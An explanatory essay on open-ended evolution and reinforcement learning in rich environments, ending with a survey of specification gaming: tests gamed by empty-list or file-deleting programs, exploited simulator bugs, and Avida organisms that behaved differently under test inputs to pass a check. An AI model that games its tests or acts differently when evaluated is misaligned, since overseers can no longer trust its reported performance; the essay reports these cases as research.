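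Taylor suggests making simulated worlds richer instead, for example by giving them more complex laws or letting programs find new sources of data on the internet. Internet access would be an especially large change, because no programmer could list in advance what a program might find there. *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2003) discusses a model that blurs the boundary between organism and environment, so that organisms are less confined to the ways of interacting that the designer chose.

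### Do real transistors make evolution easier?

Even when a simulation contains a solution, evolution might find one more easily in physical components. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020). They used a real chip with 256 configurable transistor cells to control a small wheeled robot, which was simulated during evolution. They ran evolution ten times each with the chip and several alternatives, on the simple task of driving around without hitting anything.

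| Controller | Successful runs, out of 10 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real transistor chip | 10 | 617 |
| Same chip with its transistors bypassed | 0 | none |
| Simulated array of simple threshold units | 0 | none |
| Simulated array of units that respond gradually over time | 5 | 4,056 |
| Simulated neural network with a suitable layout | 10 | 1,806 |

The transistors mattered, because the chip's wiring alone was useless. The table also suggests that evolution benefits from components whose state changes over time, whether they are real or simulated. But the neural network succeeded in every run, so this task did not require real physics. The chip was faster even though the researchers had given the network a layout suited to the task, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

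Evolving the chip still required intermediate rewards. The researchers wanted the robot to find a red and black target among obstacles that often hid it from view. Direct attempts to evolve this failed. All ten runs succeeded when the researchers first rewarded obstacle avoidance, then finding the target in an empty arena, and finally finding it among the obstacles.

### Evolution in other materials

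Thompson's results encouraged other researchers to look for useful physics outside silicon chips. *Evolution in Materio* (Harding, Miller and Rietman, 2006) reports an experiment with an ordinary liquid crystal display. Evolution chose which of 64 contacts to use and what voltages to apply. Within 100 generations, some runs produced a device that distinguished a 100 Hz tone from a 5 kHz tone, though its output was unstable. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to show that the liquid crystal was responsible for distinguishing the tones.

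Evolution is now one of several ways to make a material compute. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reviews physical neural networks, in which interactions within a material perform the computation directly, and emphasises that the material determines which basic operations are available. *Neuromorphic Programming* (2024) describes two alternatives to evolving the material. One leaves the material unchanged and trains a simple readout of its activity. The other trains a simulated model of the device and transfers the result to the real one. The second method has the problem that Bird and Layzell described, because training can use only effects that the model reproduces.

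*Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025) proposes a network of beads whose connections depend on DNA sequences. Because the DNA is part of the computing material, a laboratory could in principle mutate and select it directly. So far the evolution has taken place only in simulation. A simulation can test whether selection would improve the network, but it cannot reveal chemical effects that the model leaves out.

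### Circuits tied to one room or one chip

A circuit that relies on its surroundings may stop working when they change. Thompson's circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced as it evolved. It began to make mistakes when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit performed about 7% worse. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The liquid crystal device was more fragile. It failed if the researchers reloaded the same configuration, although two or three more generations restored the behaviour.

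Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar problems on a cheap modern chip. They loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency varied by about 6% between them. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on the other three. Two gave no output, and the third gave a completely different frequency. Even on its original chip, the evolved circuit produced pulses at irregular intervals. The fitness function counted the pulses in one second and, unlike Layzell's, did not reward steadiness.

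A circuit can also come to depend on the testing procedure. When Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits to recognise two spoken words, some configurations scored better after repeated tests, probably because charge had built up on the chip. These configurations spread through the population until a new variant discharged the chip and fitness fell suddenly. Reconfiguring the chip at random between tests solved the problem.

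Bird and Layzell compare such circuits with organisms that can specialise because their environments are stable. They write that general solutions are found only in organisms whose environments vary a great deal. Thompson planned to apply the same principle by testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature and with varying supply voltages.

Garvie and colleagues tested a small version of this idea. In ten runs, they evolved obstacle avoiders on the top half of their chip, and all of them failed on the bottom half. In another ten runs, they ran each trial on a randomly chosen half, and all ten produced controllers that worked on both. They had only one chip, so they could not test whether the controllers would work on a new one.

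An environment can be rich because its conditions vary or because it offers many physical effects to exploit, and these two kinds of richness can work against each other. If Layzell had tested each circuit in several rooms, some with no computers nearby, the radio circuits would have scored much lower. That would have helped an engineer who wanted an oscillator, but nobody would have learned that ten transistors and a circuit board could evolve into a radio. Varying the conditions removes solutions that depend on features peculiar to one setting, and it favours a new sensor only if the signal it detects is present in most of the settings.

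## Complex simulated worlds, and whether complexity is enough

A simulation can't include every physical effect found on a laboratory bench, but its designer can make it rich in other ways. It can have many niches that reward different skills, and its terrain or tasks can vary so that no single trick works everywhere. It can also contain other agents that adapt, so that a strategy stops working once opponents learn to beat it. Researchers have tested all of these, although in several of the experiments the agents improve by reinforcement learning rather than evolution.

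### Many niches at once

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses alongside the robots that had to cross them. Each robot is a simulated two-legged walker with a neural network controlling its hips and knees. It earns points mainly by moving forward. Falling deducts 100 points and ends the attempt. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

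POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and repeats these steps:

1. Choose courses whose walkers score at least 200, and mutate their stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness. Give each new course a copy of the old course's walker. Keep the course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy, which means a score between 50 and 300, and prefer courses unlike the existing ones.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
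3. Every so often, try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Up to 20 courses are active at once, and new ones replace the oldest. The training method, evolution strategies, tests 512 randomly altered copies of a network and shifts the network's weights towards those of the copies that scored well. This resembles evolution, but each course has a single walker that keeps improving, whereas an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would have a population.

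Every course rewards forward movement, so the niches differ only in the skills needed to achieve it. In the clearest example of a stepping stone, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which was a local peak. At iteration 400, a mutation produced a course with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker kept stumbling over them until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tried this walker on the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. Practice on the stumps had improved its walking on flat ground, and with further training it reached 349 points there. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training and no exchanges.

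Wang and colleagues tested whether the other niches were necessary by training new walkers directly on each of five hard courses that POET had solved. The best scores in five attempts ranged from 13.6 to 39.6 points. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles. A walker that stops with 15 points keeps them, but one that tries to jump and falls ends up with −85, so the reward is deceptive until a walker can nearly clear the obstacle.

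An engineer might instead lead the walker to a hard course through a series of easier ones. Wang and colleagues automated this by starting on flat ground and moving some of the obstacle settings one step closer to the target whenever the walker scored 200. This often worked for the easiest targets but fell well short of the harder ones. Three POET runs without exchanges between courses solved no course in the hardest category, which combines high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Runs with exchanges did solve such courses, and about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a walker in those runs succeeded.

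The comparison with a series of easier courses favours POET in two ways. First, all the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so the results don't show how often it would reach a course that somebody else had picked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular course. Second, the amount of training allowed in the comparison matched only the direct line of ancestors behind each POET solution and left out POET's training on its other courses. The runs without exchanges largely avoid both problems, so they are the best evidence here that niches help one another.

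Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier system that evolved pictures and kept the best one so far for each of many classes of object. The ancestors of a good picture had often been the best in a seemingly unrelated class.

POET's courses can combine only a few types of obstacle, so its walkers learn to cross only those obstacles, however long POET runs. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, describes the original as still facing the old problem of balancing creativity and optimisation.

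### Varied terrain and evolved bodies

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated robots and trained each body's controller with reinforcement learning. A body has a spherical head and cylindrical limbs. Mutations add or remove limbs, change their length or density, or alter the joints. Each new body starts with an untrained controller and has a lifetime of 5 million interactions with its world. Its fitness is the reward it earns at the end of that lifetime. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of only ten generations.

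The robots evolved in one of three worlds. The simplest had only flat ground to cross. The second had hills, steps and rubble that changed with every attempt, and the third added a box that the robots had to push to a goal. Gupta and colleagues ran evolution three times in each world, then trained new controllers for the ten best bodies from each world on eight other tasks, so any difference in the results came from the bodies.

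Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from varied terrain without a box did better than flat-ground bodies on five of the six tests of agility and stability, but about the same on the two tests of handling objects. Both groups' advantage grew when controllers had only a fifth as long to learn. Varied terrain thus produced bodies that were easier to control in several new tasks, but the benefit was greatest for the skills the terrain had required.

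The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of robots trained. The ten best bodies came from only three runs and may be close relatives. Some of the tests, such as pushing a box up a slope, also resemble the richer worlds. Gupta and colleagues call a body's ability to make learning easier "morphological intelligence", and *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) describes measuring it as an open challenge.

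They also found a version of the Baldwin effect, which Hinton and Nowlan had demonstrated with far simpler organisms. Evolution quickly favoured bodies that learned fast, so behaviour that ancestors had mastered late in life appeared early in their descendants' lives. These bodies were also more stable and used less energy.

Complex terrain does not always produce complex bodies. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) compared flat ground with 49 icy terrains. Each icy terrain was a row of slippery blocks, and a robot could move only by reaching into the gaps between them. The terrains differed in the height and spacing of the blocks. Auerbach and Bongard ran evolution 100 times on each icy terrain and 100 times on flat ground, and measured a body's complexity by how unpredictably its surface curved.

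When the researchers rewarded only distance travelled, bodies became more complex over time, but those from icy terrain were not consistently more complex than those from flat ground. They then selected for simplicity as well as distance, keeping a body unless another was both simpler and travelled farther. With this change, bodies from many of the icy terrains were more complex than those from flat ground, presumably because added complexity now survived only if it helped a body travel farther.

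The result was reversed in the most difficult terrains, where the blocks were tall and far apart. A harder environment is richer only if some candidates can already earn some reward in it, and here every robot got trapped in the gaps. They all travelled similar distances, so selection had little to act on, and the simplest bodies won.

The measure of complexity is also narrow. *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* repeats a criticism that it reveals little about recognisable traits, such as how many limbs a robot has. Auerbach and Bongard add that what they call mechanical complexity fell in the same terrains that favoured more complex shapes.

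### Opponents that adapt

The best-known experiment with adapting opponents used reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. At every step after a preparation period, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents could push objects and lock them in place but earned nothing directly for doing so.

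Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | few |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the field | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters | about 380 million |
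| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | not reported |

Each strategy changed what the other team needed to do. Ramps were useless to the seekers until the hiders built shelters, and nobody had to design a task to teach the seekers to use them. The argument for rich environments relies on this mechanism, and here the opponents supplied the new rewards.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, hold on to it and "surf" it across the field. The sixth was the hiders' defense against surfing, so two of the six stages came from the same flaw. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the world's design. Some hiders also ran off the field behind a shield of boxes, and others exploited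 errors in the physics.

Opponents were not enough by themselves. The researchers held the amount of data in each training step constant and removed variety from the world:

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, shapes vary | vary | vary | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | vary | vary | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, shapes vary | none | vary | 4 |
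| 1 | 3 to 9, shapes vary | none | vary | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | none | fixed | 2 |

Agents competed in every row, but the sequence stopped early in the rows without walls. With fewer players and no walls, hiders ran away, sometimes using boxes as movable shields. Adapting opponents give agents a reason to find a counter-strategy, but the environment has to make one possible.

The training method mattered too, so a world that leads to complex behaviour under one method may not do so under another. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never converged. By default, a second network used the full state of the world to predict future rewards during training. When this network had access only to what the agents could see, training with the same computing budget never got past the third stage.

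Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned general skills by training them on five new tasks and comparing them with agents that started from scratch or had learned by exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. But on another, which required building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well on the tasks involving objects as agents from the later stages. The agents' tool use looked general but seems to have depended heavily on the game.

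A variant of the game shows how poorly designers can predict what a rich world will reward. The researchers expected the hiders, who had to protect food from the seekers, to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in during the preparation period, when the seekers were frozen.

### Worlds with no stated objective

Hide-and-seek still has a score, but the simulation in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) has none, and its agents change only through mutation. Its world is a grid of up to about a million squares and holds populations of more than 60,000. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass, and they reproduce by gathering enough of each to supply an offspring. When an agent dies, its biomass stays where the agent died.

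On a map with a beach, agents that wandered inland often couldn't find the way back to water. They died there, and biomass moved steadily from sea to land. In one typical run where agents had no compass to sense direction, the population starved and died out after about 185,000 steps. In a matching run with a compass, agents began making trips inland after about 150,000 steps, eating what their dead ancestors had left and returning to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps.

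Earlier agents created that store of food by failing, and nobody had placed it there as a reward for long journeys. It was worth collecting only for agents that could get back. The same world was a dead end for agents without a compass, so a world's richness depends partly on what its inhabitants can sense.

Larger worlds also helped. Agents with a compass learned to make these trips in all four runs at every grid size from 256 by 256 upwards, while populations in smaller worlds were more likely to go extinct. Bejjani and colleagues contradict themselves on whether agents discover the behaviour sooner in small or large worlds. Layout mattered too. On a large map with an island, all four runs succeeded, but only two of four did around a lake. The researchers suggest that walking straight east or west always leads to water on the island, whereas no rule that simple works at the lake.

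These agents learned to forage, travel and attack, which is a long way from general intelligence. The study's leader, Aaron Walsman, says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that nobody yet knows whether a virtual octopus would require an enormous world or only a small, well-designed one.

The designers of that world still decided which actions existed, including eating, attacking and reproducing. *Evolving Morphological and Behavioral Diversity Without Predefined Behavior Primitives*, by Pichler and Cañamero, describes a smaller ecosystem from 2008 without these predefined actions. Its agents could only move and set energy aside for offspring, and anything more complicated had to arise from how their bodies and sensors interacted with the world.

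Populations became self-sustaining in 76 of 85 runs and showed four ways of life. "Drifters" moved in a straight line and slowed down near food. "Foragers" steered towards food, "avoiders" reacted to obstacles but did not seek food, and "allrounders" combined all these behaviours. But each population was fairly uniform, partly because all its members descended from one founder, and many populations remained drifters permanently. Removing the fitness function produced variety between runs but little within them, and it didn't reliably lead to more complex behaviour. This world was small and uniform, so drifting may have been enough to survive.

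In Bailey's (2024) *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, agents learn by reinforcement learning, but what they find rewarding changes from one generation to the next. Each agent inherits from its mother a weight for every part of its reward and an expectation of how much reward that part should provide. It revises these from experience and passes them on. In simulation, with no explicit reward for surviving, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but harmed its survival, did more of a beneficial one and responded sensibly to new objects. The system shows that a population can correct a misleading reward without a designer's intervention, although a designer still had to write the rule for revising it.

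### Where evolution has stalled

Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016), in *Sooner than Expected*, looked for the simplest task that defeats ordinary evolution. Their agent moves along a line on which some quantity, such as height, rises from one end to the other. It should walk uphill until it passes a threshold, then downhill until it passes another, and repeat. A few lines of code can do this, but evolution failed to find a controller that did it properly in 30 runs of each combination of four fitness functions and two kinds of neural network.

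Some controllers scored well by swinging back and forth without responding properly to the slope. When the fitness function rewarded an agent for its position at every step, the best agents stopped just short of the threshold, because crossing it would have changed the direction they were supposed to go. They kept collecting points there and outscored a handwritten controller that did the task correctly.

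The network was capable of the task. When the researchers set its connections by hand to produce nearly correct behaviour, evolution reached a perfect solution from there. They suggest that the difficulty is in combining the parts. A mechanism for switching direction is useless without the ability to walk both uphill and downhill, and evolving one of these abilities tends to destroy the other.

Schmickl and colleagues write that earlier experiments in evolving robot controllers without built-in structure had produced only simple behaviours, such as gaits, homing and avoiding collisions. Their results are weaker evidence against rich environments than that summary suggests. The simulated world was a line with one gradient, and every run had an explicit fitness function, so the experiments didn't test whether a richer world would have rewarded the missing parts. The researchers also deliberately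 excluded methods that encourage modular networks, such as switching between related goals. Each run had 150 agents and 300 generations, so it tested at most 45,000 controllers, compared with millions of genotypes in an Avida run.

A more complex task can be just as hard. In the river crossing task, an agent must pick up a stone and drop it in a river to reach a resource on the far bank. It earns nothing for building this bridge and loses points if it falls in. Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis report in *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification* that the task's inventors saw evolution behave much like random search. The inventors solved the problem by also testing agents on a map where the bridge was already built, so that crossing the river earned a reward before the agents could build a bridge themselves.

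Witkowski and Ikegami (2019), in *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?*, observe that most evolutionary algorithms either converge quickly or get stuck in one region of the search space, despite decades of work and growing computing power. They argue that agents will explore a wide range of strategies only in richer environments, with complicated distributions of energy and many ways to survive. The POET and hide-and-seek experiments support this, provided that the richer environment offers rewards agents can already earn.

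### Is reward enough?

In their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that pursuing a single reward in a sufficiently complex environment is enough to produce perception, memory, language, social understanding and the other abilities that make up intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose goal is to have enough food. To get it, the squirrel must recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its stores and mislead rivals who might steal them. These abilities don't need separate rewards, because in the squirrel's environment they all help it get food.

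This doesn't have to contradict the evidence that rewarding only the target usually fails, because a simple reward can still be frequent. A squirrel gets food many times a day, and slightly better memory brings slightly more of it. The reward for walking forward in POET is also simple, but the variety of courses made many different skills useful.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in a 2022 paper, *Scalar reward is not enough*, that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence, because animals and useful machines have to balance conflicting goals. They added that even if one number could produce general intelligence, maximising it would carry an unacceptable risk of unsafe behaviour.

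Another objection is that evolution or learning might fail to find general abilities even in a world where they earn the most reward. Silver and his colleagues conjectured that powerful reinforcement learning agents would acquire these abilities in practice, but they gave no guarantee of how much experience that would take. In Avida, EQU carried the largest reward, yet it never evolved when it was the only function rewarded.

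Richard Ngo, who proposed the hard paths hypothesis, pointed out that it could be true even if a generally intelligent agent would do best in most environments, because training might not easily produce such an agent. His main evidence was that researchers had expected chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs mastered each with skills that were useful for little else. The hide-and-seek agents' trouble building shelters outside the game fits this pattern.

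A practical objection is that researchers had no shortage of environments in 2020, when Ngo proposed the hypothesis, since there were plenty of games that no program could play well. Ngo replied that the question is whether different environments would have brought faster progress. Having many unsolved games doesn't show that solving them would bring progress.

### Why humanity's origin is weak evidence

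Humanity's origin is little help in judging how common easy paths are, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that general intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten if easy paths are common, and on one in a billion if they are rare. If astronomers chose a living planet at random and found general intelligence on it, the discovery would favour common easy paths over rare ones by a factor of 100 million. But humans didn't choose Earth at random. If there are a trillion living planets, general intelligence evolves on about 100 billion of them in the first case and about 1,000 in the second. Either way, everyone who asks the question is certain to find that it evolved on their own planet, so the fact that it evolved on Earth can't help decide between the two cases.

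This argument depends on there being enough planets. If there were only 1,000 living planets and easy paths were rare, the chance that anyone would exist would be about one in a million, so our existence would be strong evidence that easy paths are common. The argument also depends on a disputed principle about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. If each planet had a similar population, this would restore the full factor of 100 million in favour of easy paths. Critics object that the assumption would favour almost any theory that predicts an enormous number of observers.

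Details of our ancestors' environment might still show whether many other environments would have produced general intelligence. That would seem likely if biologists found nothing unusual about ours, but Ngo listed many features that may have mattered, including large social groups, cooked food, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or energy use, and letting only their brains evolve for 100 million years. Nobody can run this experiment, but his guess was that most species would become better at what they already do and few would reach general intelligence, because many live alone, can't handle tools or have little use for language.

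Other species provide less evidence than one might think. Elephants have large brains, long lives and complex societies but did not develop science. However, if elephants had developed it first, primates might be the species without it.

Simulations avoid this selection effect because experimenters can count the worlds that fail, such as those where populations die out on the beach or hide-and-seek games stop after two stages. But none of these simulations has produced anything close to general intelligence, so we can learn more from them about individual steps than about the whole path to it.

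### Starting from human language

A strong reply to the hard paths hypothesis is that artificial systems don't have to repeat human evolution. Language is difficult to evolve because speaking and understanding are each of little use without the other. Evolution failed in the experiments of Schmickl and colleagues because of the same kind of dependence between two abilities. Training a system on existing human text avoids this difficulty for language.

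GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave some support to this reply. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it picked up a wide range of human concepts. Ngo accepted the point about language but thought it plausible that progress from training on text alone would level off before a model could reason well.

Developers have since added other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting models write complex software and have solved open problems in mathematics. Researchers therefore got broad and powerful abilities without recreating the conditions of human evolution, and Ngo's worry that suitable training environments would take a long time to find now looks much weaker.

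The success of models trained on human text is weaker evidence about whether complexity is enough. Human text is a rich environment, but it contains the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture, so a model trained on it inherits stepping stones that people have already found. This success doesn't show that a world without human products would lead to general intelligence, or that reward alone would be enough in such a world.

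The inheritance also lets a model learn from a sparse reward. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the model chooses each token from 50,000 options. If only one answer is correct, an untrained model that picks tokens at random will produce it about once in 10<sup>94</sup> tries, so rewarding correct answers gives it nothing to learn from. A model that has learned from human text might succeed once in 100 tries. In 10,000 tries it would receive the all-or-nothing reward about 100 times, which is enough for training to build on.

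## Unexpected solutions and specification gaming

The evolved radio, the seekers that surfed on boxes and the NetHack agents that camped near the top of the dungeon all scored well in ways nobody had planned. Researchers treat some results like these as discoveries and others as failures, sometimes even when the behaviour is almost the same.

### What counts as gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

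The definition combines two questions, one about the score and one about the outcome:

| | Achieves the intended outcome | Misses the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | Success, expected or not | Specification gaming |
| **Low score** | A good solution that the score overlooks | Plain failure |

A legitimate surprise belongs in the same cell as an ordinary success, because the definition doesn't ask whether anyone expected the result.

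Software faults don't have their own cell because a fault can lead to any of the four. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. A bug had disabled its main motor, and evolution took five times as long as before, but it still found controllers that turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The arm reached the target, so the fault did not lead to gaming.

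In another case, researchers were evolving programs to reproduce a correct output stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave every program in the population a perfect score. By the definition, the others were gaming too, although their code hadn't touched the files. A candidate doesn't have to cause the fault or intend to cheat for its behavior to count as gaming.

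### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Dharna and colleagues divide the cases into two overlapping groups. In some, the score is flawed, so a candidate can earn it without doing the task even if the environment works as designed. In others, the score is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, such as a bug, that lets candidates avoid the difficult part of the task.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to find ways of travelling over land, so he rewarded their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. This score was flawed because creatures could gain speed by falling over. They evolved to be tall and rigid and fell, and some also somersaulted to keep moving.

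When a uniform pole topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. A 2-metre pole that falls once in ten seconds averages 0.1 metres per second, and a 10-metre pole averages 0.5. Taller creatures therefore score higher, even if their joints don't work together. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before rewarding movement.

A reward changed to close one loophole can still have another. To evolve creatures that jumped, Peter Krcah rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then rewarded the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well, but they were long poles with a few large blocks on top, and they toppled head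 first and swung their feet into the air. Rewarding the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment would probably have prevented this.

Software tests can fail in the same way. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and rewards a candidate for each test it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Also testing that the output contained every number in the input would have caught this. In another project, researchers limited the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to working repairs.

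Other scores leave out requirements that experts take for granted. An evolved lens system was twice as good, by the formal criteria, as designs that an earlier study had described as likely to be optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Goodhart's law

These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...".

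Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 exploits a loophole, and that these candidates outscore all the others. If an experimenter ranks 100 random candidates, the chance that any of them uses the loophole is only about 0.1%, so the score is a good guide to quality. Among a million random candidates, about ten will use it, and they will take the top places. The same score becomes misleading when the search is large enough to find candidates that exploit the loophole.

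More capable searches have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit where a poorer one would find something closer to the intended solution. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, in which a new agent earned the reward for finding a distant character by hallucinating that character on the first level. Earlier agents had missed this loophole.

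Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of a score without this problem, which *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates. A proxy reward is "unhackable" relative to the true reward if increasing the expected total of the proxy can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Some made-up figures for Sims's creatures show how a score fails this condition:

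| Creature | Proxy: average speed from the start (m/s) | True reward: average speed after settling (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies still | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffles forward | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stands tall and falls over | 0.5 | 0 |

Replacing the shuffling creature with the falling one raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so this proxy is hackable. If no creature could grow tall, the proxy would be unhackable for the remaining two. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which candidates are possible as well as on its formula.

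### Openings in the environment

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots to move across simulated ground. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells, and therefore such large time steps, that their bottom cells sank into the ground between contact checks. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back out, which added energy that had no physical source and let the robots vibrate across the floor.

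A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, and 10 millimetres in a time step of a hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, sinking ten times as deep gives the cell 100 times as much energy. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time steps. The system also produced gaits that resembled an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop.

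In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted a quick and smooth stop, so the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

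The simulator could store only numbers up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter. Software that produced an enormous force could therefore score as though it had produced none. Lehman and colleagues report that the experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

Lehman and colleagues collected many other cases of this kind:

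| Intended behaviour | What evolved | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Swim | Creatures twitched small body parts and moved unrealistically fast | Errors built up when the simulator calculated fast movements |
| Jump | Creatures knocked two of their own corners together and flew upwards | A bug in the code for collisions |
| Walk round walls in a video game | Robots wiggled up the vertical walls | A little-known bug in the game's software |
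| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A player that made a move extremely far away | Opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed |
| Play the Atari game Q*bert | An agent that finished the first level in a way that kept the game from advancing while points piled up | A bug unknown even to the game's original developers |

The Q\*bert agent raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem in such cases is that designers make a false assumption about the environment, as they can about the real world. For example, someone who sets a system to optimise traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes.

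### Where the two groups overlap

Whether a failure counts as a flawed score or a faulty environment depends partly on how researchers choose to fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe reinforcement learning agents that were supposed to learn to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards rose, but they had only learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, so that the game's own program, a fairly good player, took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a faulty environment because the researchers fixed it by changing how the environment handled its boundary. They say they would have called it a flawed score if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving. Hiders that ran away forever in a hide-and-seek game fit both groups, because the researchers added both walls and a penalty.

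A boat in the racing game CoastRunners is the standard example of a flawed score. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race but rewarded it with the game's points, some of which came from hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The same score would probably not have led the boat to circle if the targets hadn't reappeared or if there had been no lagoon. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without considering the whole environment.

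Feldt's simulator is hard to classify for a different reason. Its force calculation was part of the simulated world, but it was also part of the evaluator because the score used its output.

### Patterns in the test

Even when the score and the simulator both work correctly, the testing procedure may contain a regularity that candidates can use. Charles Ofria ran into this in Avida while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate robustness to harmful mutations from the advantage of replicating faster, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

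Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test, and some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, and then replicated quickly in the main population.

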